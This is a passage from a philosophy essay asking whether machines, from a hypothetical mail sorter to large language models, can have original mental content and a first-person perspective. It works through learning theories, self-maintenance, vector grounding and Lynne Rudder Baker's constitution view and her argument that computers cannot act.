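A better objection is that perhaps nothing is good or bad for the robot. The police dog's trainer decided what it should look for, but the training worked because the dog already wanted its reward. Lost sorting time is only a number that the engineers told the program to keep low, and it isn't bad for the robot. The objection doesn't depend on the goal having come from outside, since the dog's taste for rewards did too. If nothing is good or bad for the robot, R might have content that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes and still not be a belief *of the robot's*.

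Learning theories also have trouble with copying. Once one sorter is trained, the engineers can load its memory into a thousand new ones. None of these has learned anything, so on Dretske's 1993 assumption none has content of its own when it starts work, which is odd if the first sorter does. Elsewhere, Dretske did allow for inherited functions. Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* that Dretske distinguished functions that come from a species' evolution, which give experiences their content, from functions that an individual acquires by learning, which give thoughts theirs. A copied R doesn't fit neatly into either group.

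McNamara suggests that engineers could load a machine with states that don't represent anything yet but are "destined" to do so once the machine starts interacting with the world. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, makes a similar argument about a duplicate person who forms by accident. Lalor keeps the requirement that a state's continued presence must have the right kind of causal explanation, but thinks the duplicate's states can meet it without a long history. On Millikan's view, the copies of R may have content from the start, because they exist partly as a result of what the original R did. Her answer is the most natural of the three for software, but it implies that a machine could have content on its first day without having done anything to acquire it.

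### Purposes that belong to the organism

Some philosophers think that a thing has purposes of its own only if it keeps itself in existence, so learning alone wouldn't give an artifact any. This idea has roots in Aristotle, to whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the usual definition of an artifact. He said that natural things have their origin in themselves, while products of craft have theirs in the craftsperson. Immanuel Kant developed the contrast in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He pointed out that one wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and that a watch can't replace its missing parts or repair itself. In an organism, the parts produce and maintain one another, as when a tree grows leaves that feed it.

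Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism's existence is always at stake, because it has to keep taking in new matter to survive, and that things can therefore be good or bad for it. Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana described living things as networks of processes that continually produce their own components and boundary. They first called such systems machines and denied that they had purposes, but Varela later adopted a view much closer to Kant's. Daniel Nicholson argued in "Organisms ≠ Machines" (2013) that an organism's purposes are internal to it, because it acts to maintain itself, whereas a machine serves the purposes of somebody outside it.

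The trained sorter doesn't make its motor, and its existence doesn't depend on anything it does, even though R protects the motor by slowing the arm. If you switch the sorter off and put it in a cupboard, it will still be there next spring, while a bacterium that stops working falls apart.

Kant's comparison with the watch doesn't rule out people building something whose continued existence depends on what it does. Suppose the engineers make a sorter from a material that decays within days, so it has to rebuild itself continually from scraps of paper and string. Or suppose chemists assemble a living cell from bottled ingredients to produce a drug. Both would keep themselves in existence as organisms do, and both would be artifacts by the standard definition.

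Kant might not have counted self-maintaining artifacts as natural purposes, because he thought a natural purpose must be possible without a concept in the mind of an outside maker. If we include this requirement in the definition of a natural purpose, no made thing can have purposes of its own, but the definition then assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

An object can have a purpose given by people and still have a function of its own. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, uses the example of seedless grapes. They can't reproduce by seed, but the fruit still has the biological function of attracting creatures that will spread the plant, in this case humans, who grow new vines from cuttings. The fruit serves the growers' purpose by performing this function for the vine.

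The connection between self-maintenance and content is less clear. Self-maintenance can't be enough for content, because an oak maintains itself and we don't usually think that it represents anything. Even a candle flame maintains itself in a way, by melting the wax that feeds it. Self-maintenance isn't clearly necessary either. A hunger striker who is slowly killing herself can still believe that seven is prime, and that belief wouldn't help her survive even if she were eating.

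Followers of Jonas can reply that thoughts about prime numbers grew out of simpler ones that served the body. This may be true of human beings, but another argument is needed to show that every thinker must have started that way. Self-maintenance is more convincing as an answer to the question about the training goal. If the decaying sorter misjudged the heat of its motor, the mistake could destroy it, which would be bad for the sorter whether or not the engineers still wanted their mail.

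### Language models

Philosophers have recently had much the same argument about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A training program adjusts a vast number of settings in such a model until it predicts the next piece of text well, and usually trains it further after that. Engineers don't assign meanings to the model's inner states one by one. This raises separate questions about the meaning of the sentences the model produces and the meaning of the states inside it.

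In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a photocopier, whose output has meaning only because people wrote the original text. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare. But models also write sentences nobody has written before, which this view has difficulty explaining.

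To deal with this, they imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name. It might turn a true sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from human writing. They argue that a language model is similar. It is sensitive to whether its training text makes sense, and would presumably produce gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

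Lederman and Mahowald then describe a case that fits less well. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who had a part in the Reign of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before. They also consider models that draw new pictures and name the parts. They assume that models can do this reliably, which is safe now that models write long programs full of names they made up.

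The new name might get its reference from the intentions of the model's creators. A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its maker intended any reading to stand for a temperature. Perhaps a model's creators had a similarly general intention about its words. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and that it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. This test is like changing what the sorter's engineers wanted, and it gives the same result. They also doubt that the intentions of whoever writes the prompt are essential, since a random process might produce the same prompt. They think the reader's intentions are more promising, but an account based on readers has to explain why a sentence written by the wind in sand means nothing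 even though a reader would understand it.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, which Dennett held in one form, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this theory some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This is a weaker reply to step 5 than it may look, because Dennett thought that a system could have beliefs even if all of its content was derived. Evidence that a model has beliefs in his sense therefore isn't evidence that their content is original.

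In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss inner states as well as words. They start from Harnad's example of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each unknown word leads only to more unknown words. A language model works with long lists of numbers instead of words, but it seems just as cut off from the world. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding" and argue that only one matters here, the connection between a representation and what it represents.

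The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for this connection. The state must carry information about something in the world through appropriate causal relations, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The trained R meets both. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can too, even without cameras or bodies. In the 2023 version, their argument relied mainly on training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters reward true answers, the training will tend to preserve states that carry the information needed to produce those answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that the models therefore understand or have mental states.

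Lederman and Mahowald object that models not trained on human feedback also seem to write meaningful text. But on their own account, a sentence can be meaningful just because of where its words came from. So a model might write meaningful sentences before its inner states had any content of their own, and human feedback could still make a difference to those states.

A more serious difficulty is that the people who rate answers reward what they *think* is true. Training might therefore select for states that track the raters' opinions rather than the facts, an ambiguity like the one between a hot motor and a high sensor reading. This is less of a problem when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a post about the paper that since 2023 models have more often been part of systems that use tools. If training rewards a model for writing programs that run,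 a program that crashes counts as a failure even if it looked good to a reader.

Some critics accept that the states track the world but deny that this is enough. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that any such tracking is "parasitic" on the grounding already present in the training data. People did have to see dogs and write about them before a model could learn about dogs from text, but a pupil's beliefs aren't derived just because they came from a teacher. The critic would need to show that the people who wrote the text still determine what counts as an error by the model.

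Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Other writers consider whether the relations among a model's states could help. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats these relations as a separate kind of grounding, alongside the connection to things outside the model. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) asks whether a match between the structure of a model's states and that of the world could supply content. As with the markings on Ellis's slab of rock, a match can't be enough by itself, and the model would also have to use it.

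The function of a model's internal states is less clear when the model has only been trained to predict text. If its states for Paris and Lyon are arranged like the cities, training kept that arrangement because it helped to predict sentences about France. One could argue that it helped because the sentences were about real places, so the states are about those places too. But one could reply that training would have kept the same arrangement if the sentences had come from a long, consistent novel about a country that didn't exist.

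## Baker's view that a person could have an artifact for a body

Learning or self-maintenance might give a machine's inner states content that no engineer assigned, but those states would be beliefs only if somebody or something believed them. Lynne Rudder Baker's metaphysics implies that the believer would be a person rather than the machine. If a machine came to support a first-person perspective, a new thing would come into existence, a person with the machine as her body.

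### When one thing constitutes another

This answer relies on the relation of constitution, which Baker defines formally in her 2000 book *Persons and Bodies*. Take a thing x whose primary kind is F and a thing y whose primary kind is G, where F and G are different kinds. Then x constitutes y at a time t if and only if:

1. x and y are in exactly the same place at t.
2. At t, x is in "G-favorable circumstances", meaning the circumstances in which an F comes to constitute a G.
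3. Necessarily, whenever something of primary kind F is in those circumstances, something of primary kind G is in the same place.
4. It is possible for x to exist at t with nothing of primary kind G in the same place.
5. If y is immaterial, so is x.

One of Baker's examples is a hydrogen atom and a chlorine atom. Let x be the pair of atoms and y a molecule of hydrogen chloride, so that the favourable circumstances are chemical bonding. If any such pair bonds, there is a molecule where the pair is. But if the atoms were a mile apart, the pair would still exist and there would be no molecule, so the pair and the molecule are not identical. Unlike the circumstances that produce a hammer, those that produce a molecule don't include an intention.

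Sider (2002), in *Review of Lynne Rudder Baker, Persons and Bodies*, objects that Baker's definition of constitution can't explain how two different things can be in one place, because it simply stipulates that they are. He also imagines a world where solid objects can pass through each other and two robots of the same model each constitute a person. If one robot walks through the other, all four things are in the same place for an instant, and by Baker's definition each robot constitutes both persons, which is clearly wrong. Sider suggests requiring that a thing share parts with whatever it constitutes, and Jedwab, in *A Critique of Baker's Constitution View*, also argues for a clause about parts. Baker could accept such a clause without changing anything she says about persons.

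### Borrowed properties

Baker (2008), in *Response to Eric Olson*, distinguishes the properties a thing has in its own right from those it borrows, though it really has both. A thing has a property in its own right if its having the property doesn't depend on what it constitutes or on what constitutes it. It borrows a property if it has it because it constitutes, or is constituted by, something that has the property in its own right. For example, a hammer borrows its weight from its wood and steel, and the wood and steel borrow the hammer's price.

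Some properties can't be borrowed, including being identical with something and properties that concern other times, such as having started out as an embryo. Baker needs the second exception to answer Eric Olson, who thinks we are animals and nothing more. He pointed out that if Baker is an animal, and every animal started out as an embryo, then she started out as an embryo. But she thinks a person doesn't exist until the organism can support a first-person perspective. Baker replies that she is an animal only in the borrowed way, and that only things that are animals in their own right started out as embryos.

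Her reply also works against an argument about robots. Alexander Pruss, in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, imagines switching off a robotic person called Robby and asks whether Robby still exists. Pruss argues that the answer would have to be both yes and no, so there can't be robotic persons. One of his reasons for "yes" is that Robby is an artifact, and artifacts such as cars and vacuum cleaners still exist when they are turned off. Baker could say that Robby is an artifact only in the borrowed way. The machine still exists, but whether Robby does depends on what happened to his first-person perspective. Being switched off might be like dreamless sleep if the machine kept the capacity for that perspective, but it would be more like death if the machine lost it.

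Sider, who is critical of much of the book, thinks that Baker makes real progress in working out which properties things borrow.

### One perspective in two stages

Baker treats the rudimentary and robust first-person perspectives as two stages of one capacity. The rudimentary stage doesn't require concepts, though in some places Baker says it requires an ability to imitate. A dog can be aware of danger in a certain direction without thinking of itself as the one who is aware.

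At the robust stage, a person has a concept of herself that doesn't rely on any name or description. If amnesia made Lynne Baker forget who she was, she could still wonder how she was going to die, without wondering how Lynne Baker was going to die. In *Beyond the Cartesian Self*, Baker describes her niece's second birthday party, where a cousin started taking toys out of the girl's toybox and the girl shouted "Dammit, Donald, mine!" Baker was interested in the word "mine", which showed that the child knew the toys belonged to *her*.

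Baker, in *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, says that being able to express one's thoughts in sentences like "I hope that I won't be late" is conclusive evidence of a robust perspective. But an object can carry such a sentence without expressing a thought of its own. A greetings card may say "I wish I were with you", but the wish is the sender's. A machine's sentences would be evidence of a robust perspective only if they expressed the machine's own thoughts, and whether it has any is the question we are trying to answer.

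The same paper discusses Thomas Metzinger, who largely accepts Baker's description of this capacity but denies that any subject has it. On his theory, a conscious system builds a model of itself and can't recognise it as a model, so it experiences itself as a subject. Baker insists that "I" refers to a person, not to part of a model. If Metzinger is right, nobody would own any thoughts, whether a machine's or ours.

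Baker holds that a person has her first-person perspective essentially. If she lost it irretrievably, she would cease to exist, even if her brainstem kept her body breathing. Her body has the perspective only contingently, since it existed before it could support one and may still exist after the perspective is gone.

### A mail sorter that constitutes a person

Suppose the engineers build a much more capable successor to the mail sorter, and on its fortieth day of work it begins to support a first-person perspective. Baker doesn't discuss such a case, but her definition applies to it. The machine's primary kind is mail sorter, and it is now in the circumstances in which a body constitutes a person, so there is a person where the machine is. The machine constitutes her but isn't identical to her, because it existed for thirty-nine days without her.

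A person with a machine for a body would have her beliefs in her own right, and the machine would have them only through its relation to her. Baker says the same about human beings. In a note to *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis* (2009), she says that the person is the subject of her mental states and the organism is their subject only derivatively. Critics object that this puts two thinkers in one place.

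The mail sorter's nature depends on its makers' intentions, and it would have beliefs only because it constituted a person who had them. That person would have beliefs of her own, but what she most fundamentally is wouldn't depend on the intentions of the engineers, who may only have wanted to build a better sorting machine.

Baker's word "derivatively" makes it easy to confuse borrowing with derived content. Derived content comes from other people, whereas a borrowed property comes from what a thing constitutes or is constituted by. Baker says that when you make a promise, the sound you utter constitutes the promise. The promise might be about returning a book, and it gets that content from what speakers of the language mean by the words. The sound is about returning a book because it constitutes the promise. If we assume that people's beliefs have original content, we can find an example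 of each combination:

| | Derived content | Original content |
|---|---|---|
| Has the content in its own right | A promise | A person who believes something |
| Borrows the content | The sound that constitutes the promise | The body that constitutes the person |

The engineers could give the old sorter's state R a new derived content by changing the manual. Doing so wouldn't change the new person's beliefs, or the beliefs her body had only because she had them.

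Baker's definition means that we can't infer what a person's thoughts are about, or whose they are, from the fact that the person's body is an artifact. But it doesn't show that a machine could support a first-person perspective. Even the rudimentary stage of that perspective requires states with content, and the definition doesn't answer the objection, based on the argument from error, that a machine whose states have only assigned functions can't provide them.

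### What Baker says about inorganic bodies

Baker's own statements about inorganic bodies are more cautious, though she is confident of the general principle that what a thing is made of doesn't determine what it is. Baker (2017), in *Deep Metaphysical Differences*, gives the example of her driving licence. If the plastic melts in a fire and somebody replaces it, she still has the same licence and driving record, but a different piece of plastic constitutes the licence.

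Baker also thinks that a person could change bodies. In the 2009 paper, she says that persons are not essentially biological, and that someone who starts out with an organic body may end up with an inorganic one after enough artificial organs and prostheses. She points out that some deaf people already hear through cochlear implants, and that an artificial neuron has worked in a lobster alongside fourteen natural ones. Her rule of thumb is that a device counts as part of your body only if it is permanently in or on you and works together with the parts that keep your body going. A neural implant qualifies, but a computer across the room doesn't, even if you control it by thought.

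Baker doesn't think the material matters much to the content of a thought either. She says a German and a Saudi may share a belief about American policy even though their brains are in quite different states. In *Beyond the Cartesian Self* she says our bodies could be made of silicon or anything else, as long as they had mechanisms that could do what our brains do.

These remarks are all about people who already exist. In note 19 of the 2009 paper, Baker considers a body that is bionic from the start and says she does not know whether it is "physically possible" to create one that would come to constitute a person.

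These positions are closer than they seem. Suppose a woman has had every part of her body replaced, so that an inorganic body now constitutes her. By clause 3 of the definition, anything else of the same primary kind in the same circumstances would also constitute a person. If engineers built a second body just like hers and got it working the same way, it would constitute a person unless the relevant circumstances included having once been organic. Baker allows circumstances to include relations to other things, so she could add this requirement. But it would be hard to justify, given what she says about origins, and her note doesn't suggest it. Her doubt is about what is physically possible, not about whether the idea of such a person makes sense.

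Her remark that the origin of a first-person perspective doesn't matter comes from "Our Place in Nature", where she explains why religious believers can accept evolution. By "design" she means God's design, not an engineer's, but she states the point generally.

Baker says that if matter in outer space happened to form an exact copy of the yacht that won the 2010 America's Cup, it wouldn't be a boat, because nothing is a boat unless its intended function is to travel across water. By contrast, a first-person perspective would still be one even if it arose by accident.

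Nearly thirty years before the 2009 paper, Baker argued that machines cannot act. *Machine Intentions* roughly summarizes her reasoning as being that action requires intentions and intentions require a first-person perspective.

### Thoughts that depend on other people

Baker believes that what we can think depends on our surroundings as well as our brains. She compares a thought to a dagger in a painting. The paint is all on the canvas, but it wouldn't be a painted dagger without many relations to the world outside, including the practices that make something a dagger. Similarly, a brain state is in your head, but it wouldn't be a thought about water if you had never had anything to do with water.

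Other people are among the surroundings that matter. Baker argues for this in four steps:

1. Anyone with a robust first-person perspective has a concept of herself as herself.
2. Anyone with that concept has a public language.
3. Anyone with a public language has social and linguistic relations.
4. So anyone with a robust first-person perspective has social and linguistic relations.

Baker takes the second step because she thinks nobody could have a concept of herself without having other concepts. Her niece couldn't wish that she had more toys without the concept of a toy, which the niece learned partly by picking up things like fragile vases and hearing that they weren't toys. Following Wittgenstein, Baker argues that such concepts need a public standard of correctness. She imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has never had a language. He points at a shark and says "shark", then points at a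 dolphin and says "shark" again. He might have misidentified a dolphin or correctly identified a shark-or-dolphin, and Baker thinks nothing about a solitary Crusoe could settle which.

If Baker is right, the argument that things people make have only derived content faces a problem. According to step 4, a state's content is derived if the state has it only through other people. But on Baker's view, nobody would have thoughts about sharks, toys or herself without other people. If this makes content derived, most adult human thoughts have derived content, and step 5 is false. The argument from error faces a similar problem. Its premise is that a belief must be able to be mistaken by a standard that doesn't come from anybody else, but Baker thinks the standard for "shark" comes from a linguistic community.

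A defender could say that this is the wrong kind of dependence, because the engineers can decide that R means "bin full", but no one decides what a child's thought about sharks means. That is a real difference, but the child's standard still depends on other people. She learned it from them and accepts their corrections, and eventually she can correct them. R's label, by contrast, plays no part in anything the sorter does. So a made thing might need to take part in a shared practice to have such thoughts of its own, but its standards could still come from other people.

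Baker's argument about Crusoe is less convincing as an account of all content. She credits dogs with beliefs and desires, and describes a dog digging where it saw someone bury a bone. If the bone is gone, the dog is wrong, although it has no language. Crusoe could be wrong in the same way if he swam towards a shark expecting a dolphin. So her argument shows at most that conceptual thought needs a community. She also says that our concepts depend on a public language "at least for beings like us", so it is unclear whether a person who came into existence already having her concepts would need to have learned them from anyone.

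### The first of a new kind

Baker holds that anything that can wonder how it will die has a robust first-person perspective and is therefore a person. It is less clear whether a machine with only a rudimentary perspective would be one. Dogs and human infants both have rudimentary perspectives, but Baker counts only the infants as persons. Her reason, given in note 13 of the 2009 paper, is that a being with a rudimentary perspective is a person only if its kind "typically develops" a robust one.

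It isn't obvious which kind Baker means. In her lecture handout *How Persons Persist in Time*, Baker (2013) says that person is the only kind that develops a robust perspective. If she means that kind, the condition amounts to saying that an infant is a person if it is a person. She may instead mean the kind of body, since human organisms typically come to constitute beings who learn to think of themselves as themselves, and dogs don't. That would be more informative, but a new kind of machine has no history from which to judge what it typically comes to constitute.

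The 2007 version of the condition uses "normally" instead of "typically", and the review of *The Metaphysics of Everyday Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that "normally" can be read in two ways. On one reading, it means that most members of the kind develop a robust perspective. Suppose engineers build a hundred machines with minds like a newborn baby's. If the machines run for three years and ninety of them learn to talk about themselves, then all hundred were persons from the start. If the company cancels the project after a week, none of them ever was. It is hard to believe that whether a machine is a person now could depend on whether the company keeps funding the project later.

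If the word instead refers to what members of the kind are supposed to develop, then for a new machine this might just mean what its designers wanted. If one team wanted an artificial child and another wanted an artificial dog, and they happened to build identical machines, only the first team's machine would be a person. Whether a machine is a person would then depend on its makers' intentions, which seems to conflict with Baker's remark about origins.

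Baker's 2014 paper on persons as social entities suggests a better test. She says that a human infant has a capacity to develop the capacity to think of herself as herself, just as she has a capacity to learn to ride a bicycle, even if she never does either. We could look for this capacity in a single machine without asking about its makers or its successors. But the test may exclude some infants with severe brain damage, whom a condition about what is typical of their kind would include. The Gifford Archives, in summarising her view of babies, also note a possible gap in her argument about capacity. Reichlin thinks the distinction between rudimentary and robust perspectives is too neat.

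A machine that failed the test might still have a mind like a dog's. On Baker's view, a dog's fear is its own because the dog doesn't constitute a person from whom it could borrow the fear. By the same reasoning, an artifact with a doglike mind would have mental states of its own. Oddly, a machine could then own a simple mind but only borrow a sophisticated one. But Baker already accepts the same result for animals, since she thinks a human organism borrows its fear from the person it constitutes.

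### Weber's doubts about the perspective

Weber, in *Baker's First-Person Perspectives*, argues that Baker's notion of a first-person perspective is less clear than it looks. Baker defines the robust perspective as the capacity to think of oneself as oneself, which we obviously have. But she also assumes that the same perspective lasts over time and that nobody could divide or duplicate it, and Weber argues that none of this follows from the definition.

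Weber compares "I am glad that I am a philosopher now" with "I deeply regret that I once was a fortune-teller". The second can be literally true only if the speaker existed in the past. But being able to say it doesn't make it true, since we could say both sentences even if our lives consisted of many short-lived perspectives, each with memories of earlier ones. In Weber's view, Baker therefore faces a dilemma, because the more she builds into the notion of a perspective, the less clear it is that we have one.

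Weber asks us to imagine that surgeons divide Angela Merkel's brain and put the halves into two other people's heads. Both resulting people remember being her. Baker says that one of them may have Merkel's perspective, or neither may, and that there is a fact about this even if we can never know it. Weber finds it implausible that survival or moral responsibility could depend on such a fact. In another case, someone replaces Merkel's molecules one at a time with Vladimir Putin's. Weber argues that at some point a single molecule would have to make the difference between one perspective and another. Baker accepts that persons come into existence gradually, with no precise first moment. This helps explain when a perspective begins, but not whose it is.

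Weber reports that Baker has "little patience" with thought experiments like these. That impatience is harder to defend when a person's body is a machine, because people copy the contents of machines all the time. Suppose that on day one hundred the engineers copy everything in the new sorter's memory into an identical machine. By clause 3, if the second machine is in the same circumstances, it constitutes a person too, and she remembers the first machine's work as her own. On Baker's view, at most one of the two has the original perspective. Baker can't pick the person in the older machine on the grounds that she has the same body as before, because Baker thinks that a person can change bodies.

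Weber suggests that we could keep Baker's claim that impersonal facts can't replace the first-person perspective while giving up the idea that each perspective lasts. He doesn't endorse this, but it shows that the two ideas are separate. The puzzle about the copied sorter concerns which person, if either, was there on day forty. It needn't make us doubt that each has her own thoughts on day one hundred. If both think the bin in front of them is full, but one bin only has an envelope stuck across its mouth, the person facing that bin is wrong, whether or not she was there on day forty.

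## Baker's earlier argument that computers cannot act

Baker's later metaphysics has room for a person with a machine for a body, but her first paper on machines is much less encouraging. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues like this:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, a thing must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

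Therefore machines are not agents.

Baker had not yet distinguished the rudimentary and robust stages, but the perspective she describes here is close to the robust one. "Irreducible" means that no name or description can replace "I".

Baker finds it hard to see how anyone could settle directly whether machines can think, so for the purposes of the paper she grants that a computer has thoughts if it has internal states with content. Her argument would therefore still apply if the mail sorter's state R had original rather than derived content. She also doesn't appeal to anybody's reasons for building the machine.

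Her argument also leaves open whether a machine could have beliefs of its own. She says that a being without a first-person perspective might be conscious of what it is thinking without being conscious that the thoughts are its own. The thoughts would still belong to that being, just as a dog's fear belongs to the dog even if the dog can't think of the fear as its own.

### Why an agent has to think "I"

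Baker treats the first premise as a definition. Agents are beings that can form intentions, though they needn't put them into words. You can intend to get to a lecture on time without saying so to yourself.

The second premise relies on an account of intention that she takes from Hector-Neri Castañeda. On this account, to intend to do something is to be disposed to think and endorse a thought like "I shall do it". If Jones intends to go home, he has to connect going home with himself, not just with a man who happens to be Jones.

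Some intentions seem to be about other people, as when Jake intends for Dan to go home. Baker suggests that Jake really intends to do something himself, such as telling Dan to leave. She adds that intentions require first-person beliefs. For example, to intend to make the world safe for democracy, Woodrow Wilson had to believe that he was in a position to influence other nations, and he couldn't have believed that his own future was fixed whatever he intended.

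This is a demanding notion of agency, and Baker doesn't think dogs meet it. She accepts that they do things intentionally, but says they can't entertain propositions and so can't form the thoughts that full agency requires. Yet she concludes that machines "cannot engage in intentional behavior of any kind", so they can't lie, try to avoid mistakes or make promises. Her premises don't support so strong a conclusion. If a dog can fetch a ball intentionally without thinking "I shall fetch the ball", then a machine's inability to think such thoughts doesn't show that it can't do anything intentionally. At most, it shows that the machine can't act the way adult humans do.

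### The millionaire on the sheep farm

To show that the first-person perspective is irreducible, Baker tells a story about J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire. Someone abducts him, hits him on the head and leaves him by a road in Vermont. He can't remember his former life and barely makes a living on a sheep farm. When he reads in the newspaper about a missing millionaire named J. Johnson, he comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy without believing that he himself is.

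Then he wins the Vermont lottery. At about the same time, he reads that J. Johnson's financial empire has collapsed and that J. Johnson is a pauper. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and doesn't believe that J. Johnson is. Since he can have either belief without the other, they must be different beliefs, even though both are about the same man.

A person can refer to himself by a description, as by a name, without thinking of himself in the first-person way. When Oedipus orders his people to find the killer of Laius, he is talking about himself but doesn't know it.

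These examples are convincing. They show that some thoughts about oneself are special, and Baker still has to show that machines can't have them.

### Could anyone program a first-person perspective?

Don Berkich, a philosopher whom Baker had mentored, rightly points out in *Machine Intentions* that her third premise is too weak to support her title. If machines merely lack a first-person perspective, it follows that they don't act now, but they might later. To show that they *can't* act, she needs the premise that machines necessarily lack that perspective. She evidently means this stronger claim, since she writes that vanity, self-deception and similar attitudes are "forever foreign to the computer".

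Baker offers no test for a first-person perspective that machines would fail. Printing "I" doesn't show that a computer has one, since the label on a bottle of poison can read "Don't drink me", and a machine's use of the word "pain" is no evidence that it feels pain. Baker thinks we can't list observable conditions sufficient for a first-person perspective, just as we can't for other minds. She says this doesn't show that we could never be justified in attributing the perspective to a machine.

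Baker's main argument is that nobody could program a machine to have a first-person perspective. A program is a set of instructions, so she thinks it would need rules for turning separate pieces of information into first-person thoughts. Following Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence, she also doubts that we could supply the information, because the importance of a fact depends on a situation that rules can't fully describe. This was a serious problem for programs that worked from hand-written facts and rules, but it is less clearly a problem for systems that learn from examples.

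Her second objection is that no rule takes you from third-person facts to a first-person thought. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he had killed Laius. People reach such conclusions in such varied circumstances that Baker thinks looking for rules is futile. Any inference to a first-person belief also seems to require another first-person belief as a premise. If so, nobody could arrive at their *first* such belief by inference.

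This seems right about inference. However many facts you know about the killer of Laius, you can't deduce anything about yourself unless you also believe that you are the killer. But a program's instructions are not premises that the machine reasons from. When a blocked beam puts the mail sorter into R, the sorter doesn't deduce anything from the instruction that causes this. A first-person perspective might similarly result from a process that follows rules, without being the conclusion of any inference.

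The human brain is a good reason to take this possibility seriously. A small child doesn't work out from third-person facts that she is herself. Her neurons presumably follow laws that scientists could state without using the word "I", and at some point she starts to have thoughts she can express with it. In her later reply to Metzinger, Baker says she has no doubt that something in her brain makes her first-person thoughts possible. So being describable entirely in the third person doesn't prevent a process from supporting a first-person perspective.

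This doesn't show that a program could support one. Brains may have some necessary feature that programs lack, as Searle thinks. But Baker would then need an argument about that feature, and her point about Oedipus doesn't provide one.

Berkich's own objection is that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to "programming" a wind-up toy car by choosing one of several notched plastic discs, each of which made the car follow a particular route. A machine like this has only the information its programmers gave it, but other machines can also get information from sensors. They can learn by trial and error too, as if the toy car could cut new notches in its own disc after hitting a wall. Some programs write other programs, and others develop through repeated copying, random change and the elimination of failures.

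He is right that a machine can learn things its programmer never knew. But Baker's objection was about rules as well as programmers, and a learning machine still follows rules. Alan Turing made this point in the 1950 paper that Berkich quotes. Learning changes the machine's more temporary rules, while the rules that govern the learning stay the same. If a rule-governed process couldn't produce a first-person perspective, learning wouldn't help. Learning does make the comparison with Oedipus less apt, because the machine would no longer need anyone to supply facts from which it could infer who it was.

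*Baker's Argument*, a page of notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi that covers much of the same ground, puts the question better. The question is whether a first-person perspective is computable, meaning whether it could result from a series of small, precise steps, and not whether a programmer could write one. *Baker's Argument* admits that nobody knows, and allows a presumption that it isn't computable, because the problem is part of the wider problem of machine consciousness. Even if we accept that presumption, it is much weaker than the claim that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective.

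### Two computers and the word "I"

Someone might agree that programming isn't enough but think that future hardware could make a difference. Baker replies that the first-person perspective rules out mistakes about whose experience one is reporting. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she could be wrong about the heartburn, since it might be a mild heart attack, but nobody would correct her by saying that it is really Ralph's.

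Baker thinks that computers are always liable to mistakes of this kind. She imagines two computers, Q and R (unrelated to the mail sorter's state R). Q answers questions about both machines. It distinguishes between them when it can use their names, but when a question calls for the word "I", it answers as if it were R. If R is overheating and Q is not, Q will print both "Q is cool" and "I am overheating". Baker concludes that for a computer "I" is just another name, and she mentions Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which used "I" as a name for SHRDLU.

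The example shows that one badly designed machine could misuse a word, not that every machine must be liable to. A person learning English could also misuse "I", by thinking it meant "you", and would still have a first-person perspective.

Q may not be wrong about what "I" refers to. Suppose a surgeon secretly disconnects Smith's leg nerves from her brain and connects Ralph's instead. With her eyes closed, Smith says "My legs are crossed" whenever Ralph's are. She is talking about herself but is wrong about her legs. If a crossed cable gives Q the temperature readings from R, "I am overheating" might be the same sort of mistake. We can't tell from Q's answers alone whether it has misidentified itself or has false information about itself.

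Baker also claims that we never need first-person language to describe a computer's states. She compares computers to self-defrosting refrigerators, arguing that a refrigerator's defrosting itself is no different from its defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself. That is true, but a refrigerator has no information about which refrigerator it is defrosting.

A machine that stores information about itself can be different. Suppose a sorting office sends all its mail-sorting machines a message that sorter 17 has a loose belt and should slow down. Sorter 17 stores the message but has no record of its own number, so it keeps working at full speed. Later its sensors detect a vibration that only a loose belt could cause. It matches this to the message, registers that it is sorter 17, and slows its arm.

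Sorter 17 had information about sorter 17 all along, but at first that information didn't affect its arm. The change is a lot like what would happen to J. Johnson if he realised that he was the missing millionaire. Baker could reply that we can describe the change in the sorter by listing the connections between its memory and its motor, without mentioning "itself", but we could presumably describe the change in Johnson's brain the same way. She also can't easily object that the sorter doesn't really think, because she has agreed to count any internal state with content as a thought, and says she will understand "conceiving of its thoughts as its own" in a correspondingly weak sense.

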